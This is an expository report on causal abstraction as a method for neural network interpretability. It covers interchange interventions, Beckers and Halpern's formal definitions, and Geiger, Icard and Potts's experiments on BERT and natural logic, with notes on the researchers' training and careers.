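# Who builds causal abstraction research: philosophers, logicians and causal-inference researchers in neural network interpretability

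## What causal abstraction is and who counts as trained for it

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what happens inside a more detailed system. Scientists have used it to study weather patterns, human brains, batteries and epidemics. Much of the current work concerns artificial neural networks, the kind of software behind language models, where researchers use it to test proposed explanations of how a model reaches its answers. Philosophers, logicians, linguists and causal-inference researchers developed much of the theory alongside computer scientists. People with those backgrounds may want to know what their training adds to the work and how many people are paid to do it.

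A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that takes in numbers, which for a language model stand for pieces of text. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple fixed function, and passes the results on. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network has far more access to it than neuroscientists have to a brain, because they can read every activation on any input, overwrite any of them, and let the calculation continue.

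Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, grant that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network. But a list of several billion multiplications doesn't help a person understand the principles behind the network's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains this behaviour by the causal workings of the network's internal parts, ideally at a level a person can follow. People also use the term more loosely. Atticus Geiger lists four senses in his teaching slides, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and one of them refers to a social group, AI safety researchers with philosophical motives. Only the causal sense matters here, and any count of researchers depends on using it consistently.

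### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its method with a network that receives three numbers x, y and z and always returns their sum. The correct answers don't show how the network computes them. It might add x and y and then z, as a person would. It might also add y and z first, or combine all three in one step.

Writing the first guess as a causal model makes it testable. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. Besides the inputs, this model has three variables. S = x + y is the intermediate sum, w = z stores the third number until the final addition, and O = S + w is the output. On the input (1, 2, 3), the model gives S = 3, w = 3 and O = 6. The network is also a causal model, with one variable for each activation and the arithmetic of the layers as its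 rules. The adding algorithm is the high-level model, and the network is the low-level model.

An intervention sets a variable, or replaces its rule, to see what changes downstream. If we set S to 9 while the input stays at (1, 2, 3), the rule S = x + y no longer applies, w is still 3, and O becomes 12. The upstream variables x and y remain 1 and 2. Philosophers use the word in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process, meaning one that comes from outside the system, which need not involve human action.

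Researchers can't directly do the same thing to the network, because they don't know in advance which pattern of activations stands for "9". Instead, they take the pattern from another run. They give the network a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at the location L where the hypothesis places S. Then they give it the base input, (1, 2, 3), replace the activations at L with the recorded ones, and read the answer. Running a model on one input while fixing an internal variable to the value it takes on another input is called an interchange intervention. Many researchers know it as activation patching.

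In the algorithm, S takes its value from the source, 4 + 5 = 9, and w keeps its base value of 3, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also returns 12, it agrees with the algorithm on this swap. If it returns 6, overwriting L did not change the answer, and L is probably the wrong place to look. An output of 15 is the source's own total, which suggests that L carries all three numbers or their finished sum. An output of 9 would fit L carrying just one of the inputs, but we couldn't tell which one, since 4 + 2 + 3, 1 + 5 + 3 and 1 + 2 + 6 all equal 9.

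Geiger (2023), in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, stresses that the swapped-in values are ones the network actually takes on for some input. Each swap therefore has a definite meaning in the algorithm, and so a definite right answer, unlike a random nudge to the activations.

In probing, an older technique, a researcher trains a separate classifier to read some property, such as the value of x + y, off the activations, without intervening on the network. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may never use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this with throwing block letters spelling a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it.

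If the network and the algorithm agree on every swap, for w as well as for S, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern supplied the formal definition that most of this work adapts. The relation is always relative to an alignment map (unrelated to "AI alignment"), a function that specifies which parts of the network stand for which variable of the algorithm. Here it sends L to S and some second location to w.

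### Scoring a partial match

Real networks seldom agree on every swap, so researchers report the share that succeed. This is the interchange intervention accuracy. For a set D of pairs, each with a base b and a source s,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (b, s) \text{ in } D \text{ on which network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{number of pairs in } D}$$

Two imaginary networks both add x, y and z perfectly. In the left-first network, L holds x + y, as hypothesized. In the right-first network, L holds y + z and the network adds x afterwards, so the hypothesis is false of that network.

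| Base | Source | Algorithm | Left-first network | Right-first network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| (4, 2, 8) | (3, 9, 7) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| (1, 3, 5) | (4, 5, 6) | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| (2, 2, 2) | (5, 1, 2) | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The left-first network scores five out of five, or 100%. The right-first network scores three out of five, or 60%, even though the hypothesis is wrong about how it adds on every input. Those three matches are coincidences, because the two ways of adding give the same result whenever x and z change by the same amount between base and source, as they do in the first three rows. Across all pairs of inputs with numbers from 1 to 10, that happens only 6.7% of the time, so a large random sample of swaps would quickly reveal the mistake, though a few badly chosen ones would not.

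Three of these pairs come from the literature. Geiger and colleagues worked through the first in 2021. The third is from *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025), which gives the answer as 19 because its worked figure adds 3 and 9 to make 11. The fourth is the running example in Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*.

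Pîslar and colleagues also ran the experiment on GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer language model from OpenAI, which they trained until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. To find which quantities each layer carried, they used distributed alignment search, a method that learns by gradient descent which directions in the activations carry a given variable. Up to layer 4 they could locate x, y and z separately, so no adding had happened yet. By layer 11 they could find only the total. In the layers between, x + y fitted better than y + z or x + z, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has not reached z when it processes y, but the fit was never perfect.

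The hypothesis that the network holds x + y + z did score perfectly at every layer, but that score is close to worthless. Swapping in everything the output depends on produces the source's answer however the network computes it. High accuracy therefore means little unless we know how much the hypothesis claims.

Low and middling scores are harder to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation is mostly right if 70% of swaps succeed, or whether it could be completely misleading. The right-first network suggests that it could be. They propose letting different algorithms cover different inputs, and reporting how many inputs a hypothesis covers at a given accuracy. On a second task, evaluating short true-or-false formulas, no single algorithm matched the network perfectly on more than about half of the 64 possible inputs, but one combination of two reached 75%. Reporting coverage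 this way is more informative than giving a bare percentage, though combining algorithms makes the explanation more complicated. The formal theory doesn't settle how high a score should be, because Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper defines approximate abstraction with a cutoff and leaves the analyst to choose it.

Even so, the measure catches problems that ordinary testing misses. Stanford AI Lab points out that a model can get every answer right and still score imperfectly under swaps, a sign that it may go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turned the same operation into a method for training a network towards the structure of a chosen algorithm. The definitions are still in use, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies them to addition inside Llama, Meta's family of language models, and computes the accuracy in the same way.

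### What philosophy, logic and causal inference each supply

To claim that a network "really" adds x and y first is to claim that a physical process implements an algorithm, and philosophers have argued for decades over what that requires. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) review the dispute in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Hilary Putnam first proposed that a system implements a computation if its states map onto the computation's states and the two go through matching steps. Later arguments, some of them Putnam's own, showed that this condition is too weak, because with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, almost anything implements almost anything. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also stand in the right causal relations. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but a version of the problem remains for neural networks because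 someone still has to choose the alignment map.

The idea of explanation used here also comes from a philosopher. James Woodward holds that explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it, and so answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Researchers use interchange interventions to answer such questions about a neural network. Gualtiero Piccinini, among others, denies that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. If he is right, a perfect score on every interchange intervention would establish a causal fact about the network but would not yet be a computational explanation of it.

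On the philosophical account of representation that Geiger and colleagues use, activations represent something only if they carry information about it, the system uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent it. The adder meets all three conditions, of which probing tests only the first. After the swap, L holds the pattern for 9 although the network's first two inputs, 1 and 2, sum to 3, and this error leads the network to output the wrong answer, 12.

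Logic is used to work out which inferences about interventions are valid. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, gave axioms for this in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*. The simplest is effectiveness, the rule that X equals x after an intervention sets X to x. Recursiveness rules out cycles, so if S affects O through a chain of any length, O cannot affect S. Under reversibility, if setting Y to y makes W equal w, and setting W to w makes Y equal y, with everything else the same in both cases, then both equalities hold without either intervention. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) restates a central result, that a short list of such axioms is sound and complete for models whose equations always have exactly one solution. This means that the statements provable from the axioms are exactly those true in all such models.

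The same style of reasoning solves a practical problem with language models. Networks usually spread a quantity over many neurons, which carry other quantities as well. "Set S to 9" then becomes an operation on a whole block of activations, and it is not obvious that this counts as intervening on a single variable. Geiger and colleagues test it against two laws. First, interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order. For example, setting S to 9 and w to 6 makes 15 whichever comes first. Second, a later intervention on the same variable must override the earlier one. Operations with this algebraic structure behave just like setting ordinary variables, so the rest of the theory applies to them. A logician would recognise the structure from the semantics of first-order predicate logic, where one changes the value that an assignment gives to a variable.

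Causal models come from causal inference, the study of how to work out what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s and credits computer science, econometrics, epidemiology, philosophy and statistics with major contributions. Much of the field's work addresses a problem that neural networks do not pose. An epidemiologist cannot observe every cause of a disease or rerun a patient's life with one thing changed, but a researcher with a copy of the network can do the equivalent of both, as Geiger and colleagues stress in their 2021 paper. Interpretability researchers can still use the field's language of models and interventions, and some of its tools. Mediation analysis, for instance, separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. Even before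 its use on neural networks, it relied on fixing a variable to the value it would take under a different input. Techniques for estimating effects from patchy data probably carry over much less.

### Who counts, and as what

A researcher counts as formally trained if they have a graduate degree or dissertation in philosophy, logic, mathematics or causal inference, because this category records training in causation, explanation and proof. Linguistics and cognitive science go in a separate column because they provide expertise in the subject the network is dealing with. That expertise matters a great deal at the start of the 2021 method, when researchers write down a candidate algorithm, and the paper names linguistics and the cognitive sciences as natural places to find one. Anyone can write an algorithm for adding three numbers, but writing one to determine whether "no baker eats bread" contradicts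 another sentence takes a theory of quantifiers and negation.

The choice changes the totals. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), the first version of the main theory paper, lists Geiger and Potts in Stanford's linguistics department and Icard in its philosophy department. By address alone, one of the three counts as formally trained if linguistics and philosophy are separate columns, and all three do if the columns are merged. But an address doesn't show what someone's degree is in, and people move between departments, so the rule is based on what someone studied and wrote a dissertation on.

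Someone with a computer science doctorate and a dissertation in logic is a borderline case, because the dissertation meets the rule but the degree title doesn't. Leaving these people out would be arbitrary, since logicians work in philosophy, mathematics and computer science departments and may prove the same theorems in all of them. But they also hold a credential that AI employers recognise at once, so a total that included them without saying so would mislead a philosopher weighing up the field. The report should therefore give its totals with and without them.

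A paid post is a salaried job, fellowship or funded studentship in which work on causal abstraction is a substantial part. A doctoral student on a stipend who spends most of the week on it holds a paid post. A co-author who helped with a single paper does not, nor does a professor who proved a theorem about abstraction some years ago but no longer works on it. Working time is measured in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full working time or several people's part-time work adding up to it. Two professors who each give two days a week and one full-time student therefore make three paid posts but only 1.8 FTE. Degrees and job titles are usually on public record, but hardly anyone publishes how they divide their week, so any FTE figure is an estimate with a wide margin of error.

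## Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern: the formal definition and its authors' careers

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern wrote the definition of causal abstraction that interpretability researchers now adapt in 2018, and illustrated it with elections, pixels and falling objects rather than language models. Scientists often have both a detailed and a simple causal model of the same system, and Beckers and Halpern were working on the older question of when the simple model is a faithful summary of the detailed one.

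Total cholesterol is a good example of a summary that fails. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) describe how researchers once thought total blood cholesterol caused heart disease, and tested this with diets that raised or lowered it. Some found that higher cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others that it led to less. The total combines LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it, so two diets can increase the total by the same amount and have opposite effects. "Raise total cholesterol" therefore describes several different interventions, and a model that contains only the total can't predict their effects.

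### Grouping fine variables into coarse ones

One response is to build the coarse variables out of the fine ones, merging only what behaves alike. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, did this for images. They wanted to know which feature of an image causes some behaviour T in whoever or whatever is looking at it. Their rule puts two images i and j in the same class if showing either one gives the same probability of the behaviour:

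$$i \sim j \quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(T \mid \text{man}(I=i)) = P(T \mid \text{man}(I=j))$$

Here "man" means that an experimenter changes only the pixels. The "visual cause" of T is the variable that records which class an image belongs to.

In their running example, one hidden coin toss puts a vertical bar in the image and also makes the behaviour more likely by a route that bypasses the image. Another coin toss puts in a horizontal bar, which the viewer responds to. Both bars predict the behaviour, but painting in a vertical bar doesn't change the behaviour, so only the horizontal bar is a visual cause. Sorting the images by what they cause therefore gives two classes, with and without a horizontal bar. Sorting them by what they predict gives four classes if one bar is a stronger clue than the other (neither bar, only a vertical one, only a horizontal one, or both). Chalupka and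 colleagues proved that, except in very rare cases, each causal class is made up of whole predictive classes. A researcher can therefore sort images into predictive classes by observation first, and then needs only one experiment per predictive class.

In a follow-up, *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) dropped the assumption that the effect is known in advance. They simulated the activity of 100 neurons across 10,000 images. Horizontal bars set off a pulse of activity 80% of the time, and vertical bars set off a 30 Hz rhythm equally often. Half of the neurons did not respond to the images and sometimes fell into a strong rhythm of their own. The algorithm identified the bars as causes and the pulse and 30 Hz rhythm as effects. It excluded the irrelevant rhythm, which ordinary clustering would have picked up.

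The three authors all worked at Caltech, Krzysztof Chalupka in computation and neural systems, Pietro Perona in electrical engineering, and Frederick Eberhardt in humanities and social sciences. Their method produces a coarse cause and a coarse effect. It doesn't provide a way to compare two complete models with many variables each, which we need if somebody proposes a whole algorithm as an explanation.

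### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues supplied that comparison. They start with two maps. The map τ turns each state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level one, for example by averaging. The map ω turns each allowed low-level intervention into a high-level intervention. The high-level model is an "exact transformation" of the low-level one if, for every allowed intervention i,

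$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,do(i)}\big) = P_H^{\,do(\omega(i))}$$

We get the same probabilities whether we intervene on the detailed system and then summarize the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the simple model.

They also require ω to preserve the order of interventions. For example, removing two light bulbs from a room extends the intervention of removing just one of them, and the translated interventions must stand in the same relation. Without this condition, an untouched system could correspond to a high-level model that somebody has intervened on.

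They proved that three common simplifications can be exact: dropping variables, averaging many small variables into a few large ones, and replacing a process that unfolds over time with its final equilibrium. Each proof depends on a restricted list of interventions, and the simplification would fail with a longer list.

The seven authors came from machine learning and informatics groups at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the universities of Cambridge and Amsterdam, and from a joint Max Planck and ETH centre. The Dutch research council and the European Research Council funded part of the work. Sebastian Weichwald, one of the two lead authors, has since moved to the Copenhagen Causality Lab, according to his undated alumni page at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen.

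### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) objected that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. (The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019, and people usually cite it with that year.) For example, a model of an election and a model of a gas might both allow no interventions and have a single starting condition with probability 1, so that each can end up in only one state. If τ maps every state of the election to the gas's one possible state, and a second map does the same in reverse, each model is an exact transformation of the other.

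The trick works because we were free to pick convenient probabilities. Beckers and Halpern's *uniform transformation* removes that freedom: whatever probabilities the low-level model has, some high-level probabilities must make the match exact. They proved that this amounts to a condition with no probabilities in it at all. Call a setting of everything that a model takes from outside, such as a network's inputs, a context u, and write M(u, i) for the state that the model reaches from u under intervention i. Then some map τ_U from low-level to high-level contexts must satisfy

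$$\tau\big(M_L(u, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u), \omega(i)\big)$$

for every context and every allowed intervention. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) escapes the objection differently, in a framework where the condition on interventions holds independently of the probabilities.

Uniform transformations still allow cheating through ω, because nothing ties it to τ. For example, consider two models of a pair of switches. In the "copying" model, switch 2 always copies switch 1, and in the "separate" model the two are independent. Suppose the copying model allows only interventions on switch 1, and the separate model allows only interventions that set both switches to the same position. The switches then always match, and if ω pairs up these interventions, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though switch 1 affects switch 2 in only one of them.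 A uniform transformation also permits a "high-level" model that, instead of summarizing the low-level one, adds variables that match nothing in it.

The notion of *τ-abstraction* deals with both problems. Every high-level state must now correspond to some low-level state, and τ alone determines how interventions translate. A low-level intervention translates to "set Y to y" if the low-level states it allows correspond to exactly the high-level states in which Y is y. If no such Y and y exist, the intervention has no translation.

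A modeller can still hide a failure by trimming the list of allowed interventions. Beckers and Halpern's example is an object with a velocity v, a height h and a mass m, summarized by its kinetic energy ½mv² and its potential energy 9.81mh. If we only set all three quantities at once, the two energies are a τ-abstraction. The abstraction fails if we can also set the mass alone. Any pair of energies is possible at any mass, so this intervention translates as doing nothing, yet doubling the mass doubles both energies. A *strong abstraction* must hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation, and every high-level intervention must be the translation of some low-level one. The energy model fails this test, but Beckers and Halpern still consider it sensible and useful, so they don't regard the strictest notion as the right one for every purpose.

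*Constructive abstraction* adds the condition that we can sort the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group of leftovers that we ignore. Each high-level variable then depends only on its own group. Beckers and Halpern expected this notion to come up most often in practice. They also conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, given a few technical conditions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) takes up the conjecture again.

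### A small example

The adding algorithm from the previous section computes S = x + y, w = z and O = S + w. A tiny example network takes digits from 0 to 9 as its inputs x, y and z. Its variables a, b and c copy x, y and z respectively. Another variable, q, holds x × y, but no other variable depends on it. The output is o = a + b + c.

Group a and b together as S, with S = a + b. Let c stand for w and o for O, and put q among the leftovers. On the input (1, 2, 3), some interventions work out like this:

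| Intervention on the network | Translation | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 | 6 |
| a = 4 and b = 5 | S = 9 | 12 | 12 |
| a = 9 and b = 0 | S = 9 | 12 | 12 |
| c = 6 | w = 6 | 9 | 9 |
| q = 50 | None | 6 | 6 |
| a = 4 | No translation | 9 | – |

The network and the algorithm agree wherever a translation exists, and would on every other input too, so the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Setting a alone has no translation because it fixes only part of S. Setting q translates to doing nothing, which is correct here because q has no effect on anything.

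If the network instead outputs 2a + b + c, setting a and b to 4 and 5 gives 16, and setting them to 9 and 0 gives 21, although both translate as S = 9. This repeats the cholesterol mistake of merging low-level settings that have different effects, and no rule for O can repair it.

The original tiny network has a second constructive abstraction. If we group b with c instead, the algorithm that adds y and z first fits just as well, because this network keeps all three numbers separate until the last step. A perfect match with one algorithm therefore doesn't rule out another. Neurons in real networks seldom fall into such neat groups, so later theorists needed the algebraic laws for interventions described earlier.

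### Measuring near misses

Eberhardt, whom Beckers and Halpern had thanked for comments on their first paper, co-wrote the next one, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019). It starts from the observation that high-level models in science are rarely exact, and uses El Niño as an example. Chalupka and colleagues had condensed detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the equatorial Pacific into one coarse variable for each. One state of the temperature variable matched what climate scientists call El Niño, but the coarse model predicted the detailed system only roughly.

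To put a number on "roughly", Beckers and colleagues compare the two sides of the earlier equation and take the worst gap:

$$d_\tau(M_L, M_H) = \min_{\tau_U}\,\max_{i,\,u}\; d\big(\tau(M_L(u,i)),\; M_H(\tau_U(u), \omega_\tau(i))\big)$$

Here d is a distance between high-level states, ω_τ is the translation that τ determines, and the minimum is taken over the ways of matching contexts. If the result is at most α, the simple model is an approximate abstraction with error α. An error of zero gives the exact definition.

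This differs from interchange intervention accuracy, which ignores how large the errors are. Suppose the tiny network can't output anything above 20, so it returns 20 when the total is 27. If we swap a and b between randomly chosen inputs, it agrees with the algorithm 91.6% of the time, but its worst error is 7. Another network that always returns one too many has an accuracy of 0% and a worst error of 1. Which network is the better match depends on what we want the explanation for, and Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of distance to the analyst.

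They also offer less strict measures for models with probabilities. One averages the gap over contexts, and another gives the probability that the gap exceeds a threshold. A further version weights low-level interventions by how likely they are. For example, when we set a room to 70°F, we don't expect the heater to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, even though the average temperature could still be 70°F. An analyst who knows that the heater has a fan can give such cases very little weight.

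For constructive groupings, they prove that whenever the high-level model is an approximate abstraction, it is an exact abstraction of another low-level model with the same variables but different rules. An approximate explanation of a neural network is thus an exact explanation of some other network. This is only mildly reassuring, because the theorem sets no limit on how much the two networks differ. We also can't calculate the worst-case distance for a language model, because that would mean trying every input and every intervention. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps, which can easily miss the worst case.

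### Who did this work, and on what money

Beckers wrote both papers from Utrecht University's department of philosophy and religious studies, and Halpern from Cornell's computer science department. For the first, Halpern acknowledged funding from the US National Science Foundation, the Army Research Office and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Beckers acknowledged a European Research Council project and the Belgian American Educational Foundation. None of these funders is an AI company. The paper's link to AI comes in its closing list of future topics, where Beckers and Halpern suggest that abstraction could help with explainable AI. They write that often we do have a causal model, but it is too complicated for people to understand.

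Beckers's training covers much of what this field draws on. According to his CV, which is undated but runs into 2025, he took a master's degree in philosophy at Leuven in 2006, with a dissertation on Wittgenstein and the ethical. He spent some time as a part-time actuarial intern and took a second master's degree, in mathematics, in 2011, with a dissertation on deduction in an extension of first-order logic. His doctorate, also from Leuven, is in computer science (2016). Its subject was actual causation, the question of which events caused a particular outcome, as opposed to what generally causes what. He has since held seven fixed-term posts:

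| Years | Institution | Department or institute | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Cornell | Computer science | Joseph Halpern |
| 2018–2019 | Utrecht | Philosophy and religious studies | Jan Broersen |
| 2019–2021 | LMU Munich | Center for Mathematical Philosophy | Stephan Hartmann |
| 2021–2023 | Tübingen | Machine learning research cluster (ethics and epistemology) | Konstantin Genin |
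| 2023–2024 | Amsterdam | Institute for Logic, Language and Computation | Robert van Rooij |
| 2024–2025 | Cornell | Computer science | Joseph Halpern |
| 2025 onward | University College London | Statistical science | Ricardo Silva |

He also made shorter visits, including to Eberhardt at Caltech in January 2019 and, in 2022, to James Woodward, the philosopher whose account of explanation underlies much of this work.

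Beckers's career shows that someone with his training could find paid research on causality for most of a decade, in departments of philosophy, logic, computer science and statistics, and could co-write the field's central definition while employed by a philosophy department. Co-writing it did not quickly lead to a permanent job, and six years and several posts later he was still a postdoctoral researcher.

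None of the seven posts was at an AI laboratory, but we can't conclude much from that. A CV doesn't show which other jobs a person applied for, turned down or never wanted. Beckers also finished his doctorate five years before Geiger and colleagues tested causal abstraction on neural networks, so his early posts don't show what laboratories want now. And he is a single case, picked because he wrote a well-known paper, so we can't tell from him how people with similar degrees usually fare.

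He is also hard to classify in a headcount. Either of his master's degrees or his dissertation would clearly qualify him as formally trained. But only two of the 20 main publications on his CV have "abstraction" in the title, and most of the others concern actual causation, counterfactuals, harm and moral responsibility. He is still involved in causal abstraction and gave a keynote at a 2025 workshop on it, but his current post is part of a project on causality in healthcare and AI, so it probably doesn't count as a paid post in the field.

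In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) works out what "would have happened" means in systems that remain partly random even after we have listed every cause. He sketches how this could generalize causal abstraction but leaves the details for later. He also notes that the theory suits systems people have built, including AI systems, because we can know that the list of causes is complete. He mentions a separate analysis of language models along these lines.

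The latest record of Beckers, from November 2026, still gives a University College London address. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) calculate how precisely data can determine, for example, the chance that a smoker with cancer would have avoided it by not smoking. His co-author, David Watson, lists affiliations with King's College London and an AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, although their case study is about choosing medical treatments.

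## Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts: from natural logic to interchange interventions

Beckers and Halpern's definition specifies when a simple model matches a detailed one, but researchers must propose the simple model themselves. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, who applied the definition to neural networks at Stanford, took theirs from natural logic, a set of inference rules that apply directly to ordinary sentences.

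"She danced" entails "she moved", because dancing is a kind of moving, and a plain statement usually stays true when we replace one of its words with a more general one. "Not" reverses the direction of entailment, so "she did not move" entails "she did not dance". "Every" reverses it for the noun that follows but not for the verb, so "every dog barked" entails "every terrier made a noise". Logicians call a position downward monotone if the direction reverses there.

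Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning turned such rules into an algorithm for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). The algorithm lines up the words of the two sentences, works out how each pair relates, and combines these relations phrase by phrase until it has a single relation between the sentences. Geiger and his co-authors later looked for the intermediate relations inside a neural network.

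Stanford researchers had tested neural networks on natural logic before. According to the Stanford NLP Group's *Natural Logic in NLP*, they used artificial data to show that tree-structured networks could generalize as the task requires. They then compiled SNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs for training and testing.

### An undergraduate thesis on what networks can infer

Geiger took up the subject as an undergraduate. His CV gives his honours thesis title as *Can Natural Language Inference Models Perform Natural Logic Reasoning?* Potts, Icard and the linguist Lauri Karttunen advised him, and he won a grant for the research in 2018. He generated artificial sentence pairs from a logical model and designed a special-purpose network to label them. The thesis won Stanford's Firestone Medal.

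Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences* that collections of natural sentences rarely come with a good measure of how complex their meanings are. Artificial sentences help because the researcher who generates them controls how many quantifiers ("every", "some", "no") interact.

A network can also fail a hard test because its training data didn't contain enough information. To rule out this explanation, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) insisted in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that tests be fair. In the hardest version of their task, the training set is provably the smallest one from which a simple symbolic model could learn to solve every test problem.

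Success on such tests is harder to interpret. The argument for them goes back to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that anyone who understands "the puppy loves Sandy" must also understand "Sandy loves the puppy", because the mind recombines the same parts by the same rules. A network that handles new combinations may do the same, or it may get the right answers some other way. Harder tests make the alternatives less likely but can't rule them out.

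### Entailment and negation inside BERT

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, looked inside the network instead. They narrowed the question to one rule, that "not" reverses entailment. To test it, they made 2,678 problems by replacing one noun in sentences from SNLI with a more general or more specific one. For example, "the three children are not holding plants" entails "the three children are not holding flowers", but the reverse order is neutral. "Not" affects the replaced noun in 1,202 of the problems.

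They mainly studied BERT, a language model from Google. After training on SNLI, BERT solved 94.4% of the problems without "not" and 2.2% of those with it. Guessing would give about 50%, so BERT was almost always ignoring the "not". SNLI has only 38 problems with negation in both sentences. This shortage might explain the failure, but adding a collection with about 18,000 such problems to the training data hardly changed the results.

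Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT further on some of their own problems containing "not" and tested it on problems with nouns that had not appeared under negation in that training. BERT now solved 90.0% of the test problems and did about as well on SNLI as before. The researchers still considered this weak evidence that BERT had learned the rule, since no formal result connects passing such a test to a particular internal structure.

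So they wrote the rule down as an algorithm with one intermediate variable:

1. Work out the relation between the two nouns, and store it as *lexrel*.
2. If the sentences contain "not", return the reverse of *lexrel*.
3. Otherwise, return *lexrel*.

They credit Icard's 2017 paper *From Programs to Causal Models* with the insight that an algorithm like this is also a causal model. We can therefore ask what the output would have been if *lexrel* had taken a different value, and ask the same about the part of BERT that is supposed to store it.

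Suppose BERT has to decide whether "these are not trees" entails "these are not elms". It does, so the right answer is entailment. Now suppose we replace the activations at the location where BERT is thought to store which noun is more specific. The new activations come from another problem, where the first noun is "pugs" and the second is "dogs". BERT should now treat the first noun as the more specific one. Because "not" reverses the direction of entailment, its answer should change to neutral. If it doesn't, BERT must store that information somewhere else.

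BERT has 12 layers and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for every word at each layer. The search covered 36 locations: the vectors at each layer for the two nouns and for a special marker at the start of the input. Probing was little help in choosing among them, because a probe could read *lexrel* well at 34 of the 36. Geiger and colleagues tried a random sample of swaps at every location and picked the most promising location, the third-layer vector for the second noun. They then ran a swap there for every pair of problems, about 7 million in all.

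BERT matched the algorithm on every swap within each of four separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 problems. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 problems would be below one in 100 million, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. But the largest group contains less than 4% of the problems and only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns, so the match is only partial, as the paper's title says.

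Geiger and colleagues listed several reasons why they might have missed a better match. They had fully tested only one location. BERT might store *lexrel* in different places for different inputs, or in only part of a vector. They had found the groups with a quick search that isn't guaranteed to find the largest ones. Finally, they described the method as "not yet formally grounded".

### Testing a whole tree of hypotheses

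Geiger was already working on the theory in spring 2020, when he gave a guest lecture on causal abstraction and neural networks in the logic seminar of Stanford's philosophy department. The next year he published *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with Hanson Lu, Icard and Potts. They adopted Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction as the relation that successful swaps are evidence for. Constructive abstraction suits neural networks because the simple model can leave out most of the network's connections.

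Their experiment reused the artificial sentences from 2019. A typical problem is to decide how "every silly professor sells not every book" relates to "every silly professor sells not every chair" (the correct answer is "neutral"). On the hardest version of the test, BERT scored 88.5%, compared with 80.2% for a special-purpose tree-shaped network in 2019. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, scored 46.3%, although both it and BERT had learned the training problems almost perfectly. BERT without its earlier training on ordinary text scored about 49%.

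BERT may plausibly have built something like MacCartney and Manning's tree of relations. Testing the whole tree would have been too ambitious, so Geiger and colleagues made a set of simplified algorithms. Each has a single intermediate variable, the relation between the two sentences' versions of one word or phrase.

Their example of a swap, with a verb added, starts from the contradictory sentences "some happy baker sings" and "no baker sings". The first noun phrase, "happy baker", is more specific than the second, "baker". If we replace this relation with the one from a problem that compares "happy person" with "happy baker", the algorithm treats the first phrase as more general. It then answers "neutral", because "some happy person sings" leaves open whether any baker does. The network should give the same answer when we swap the activations that carry the relation.

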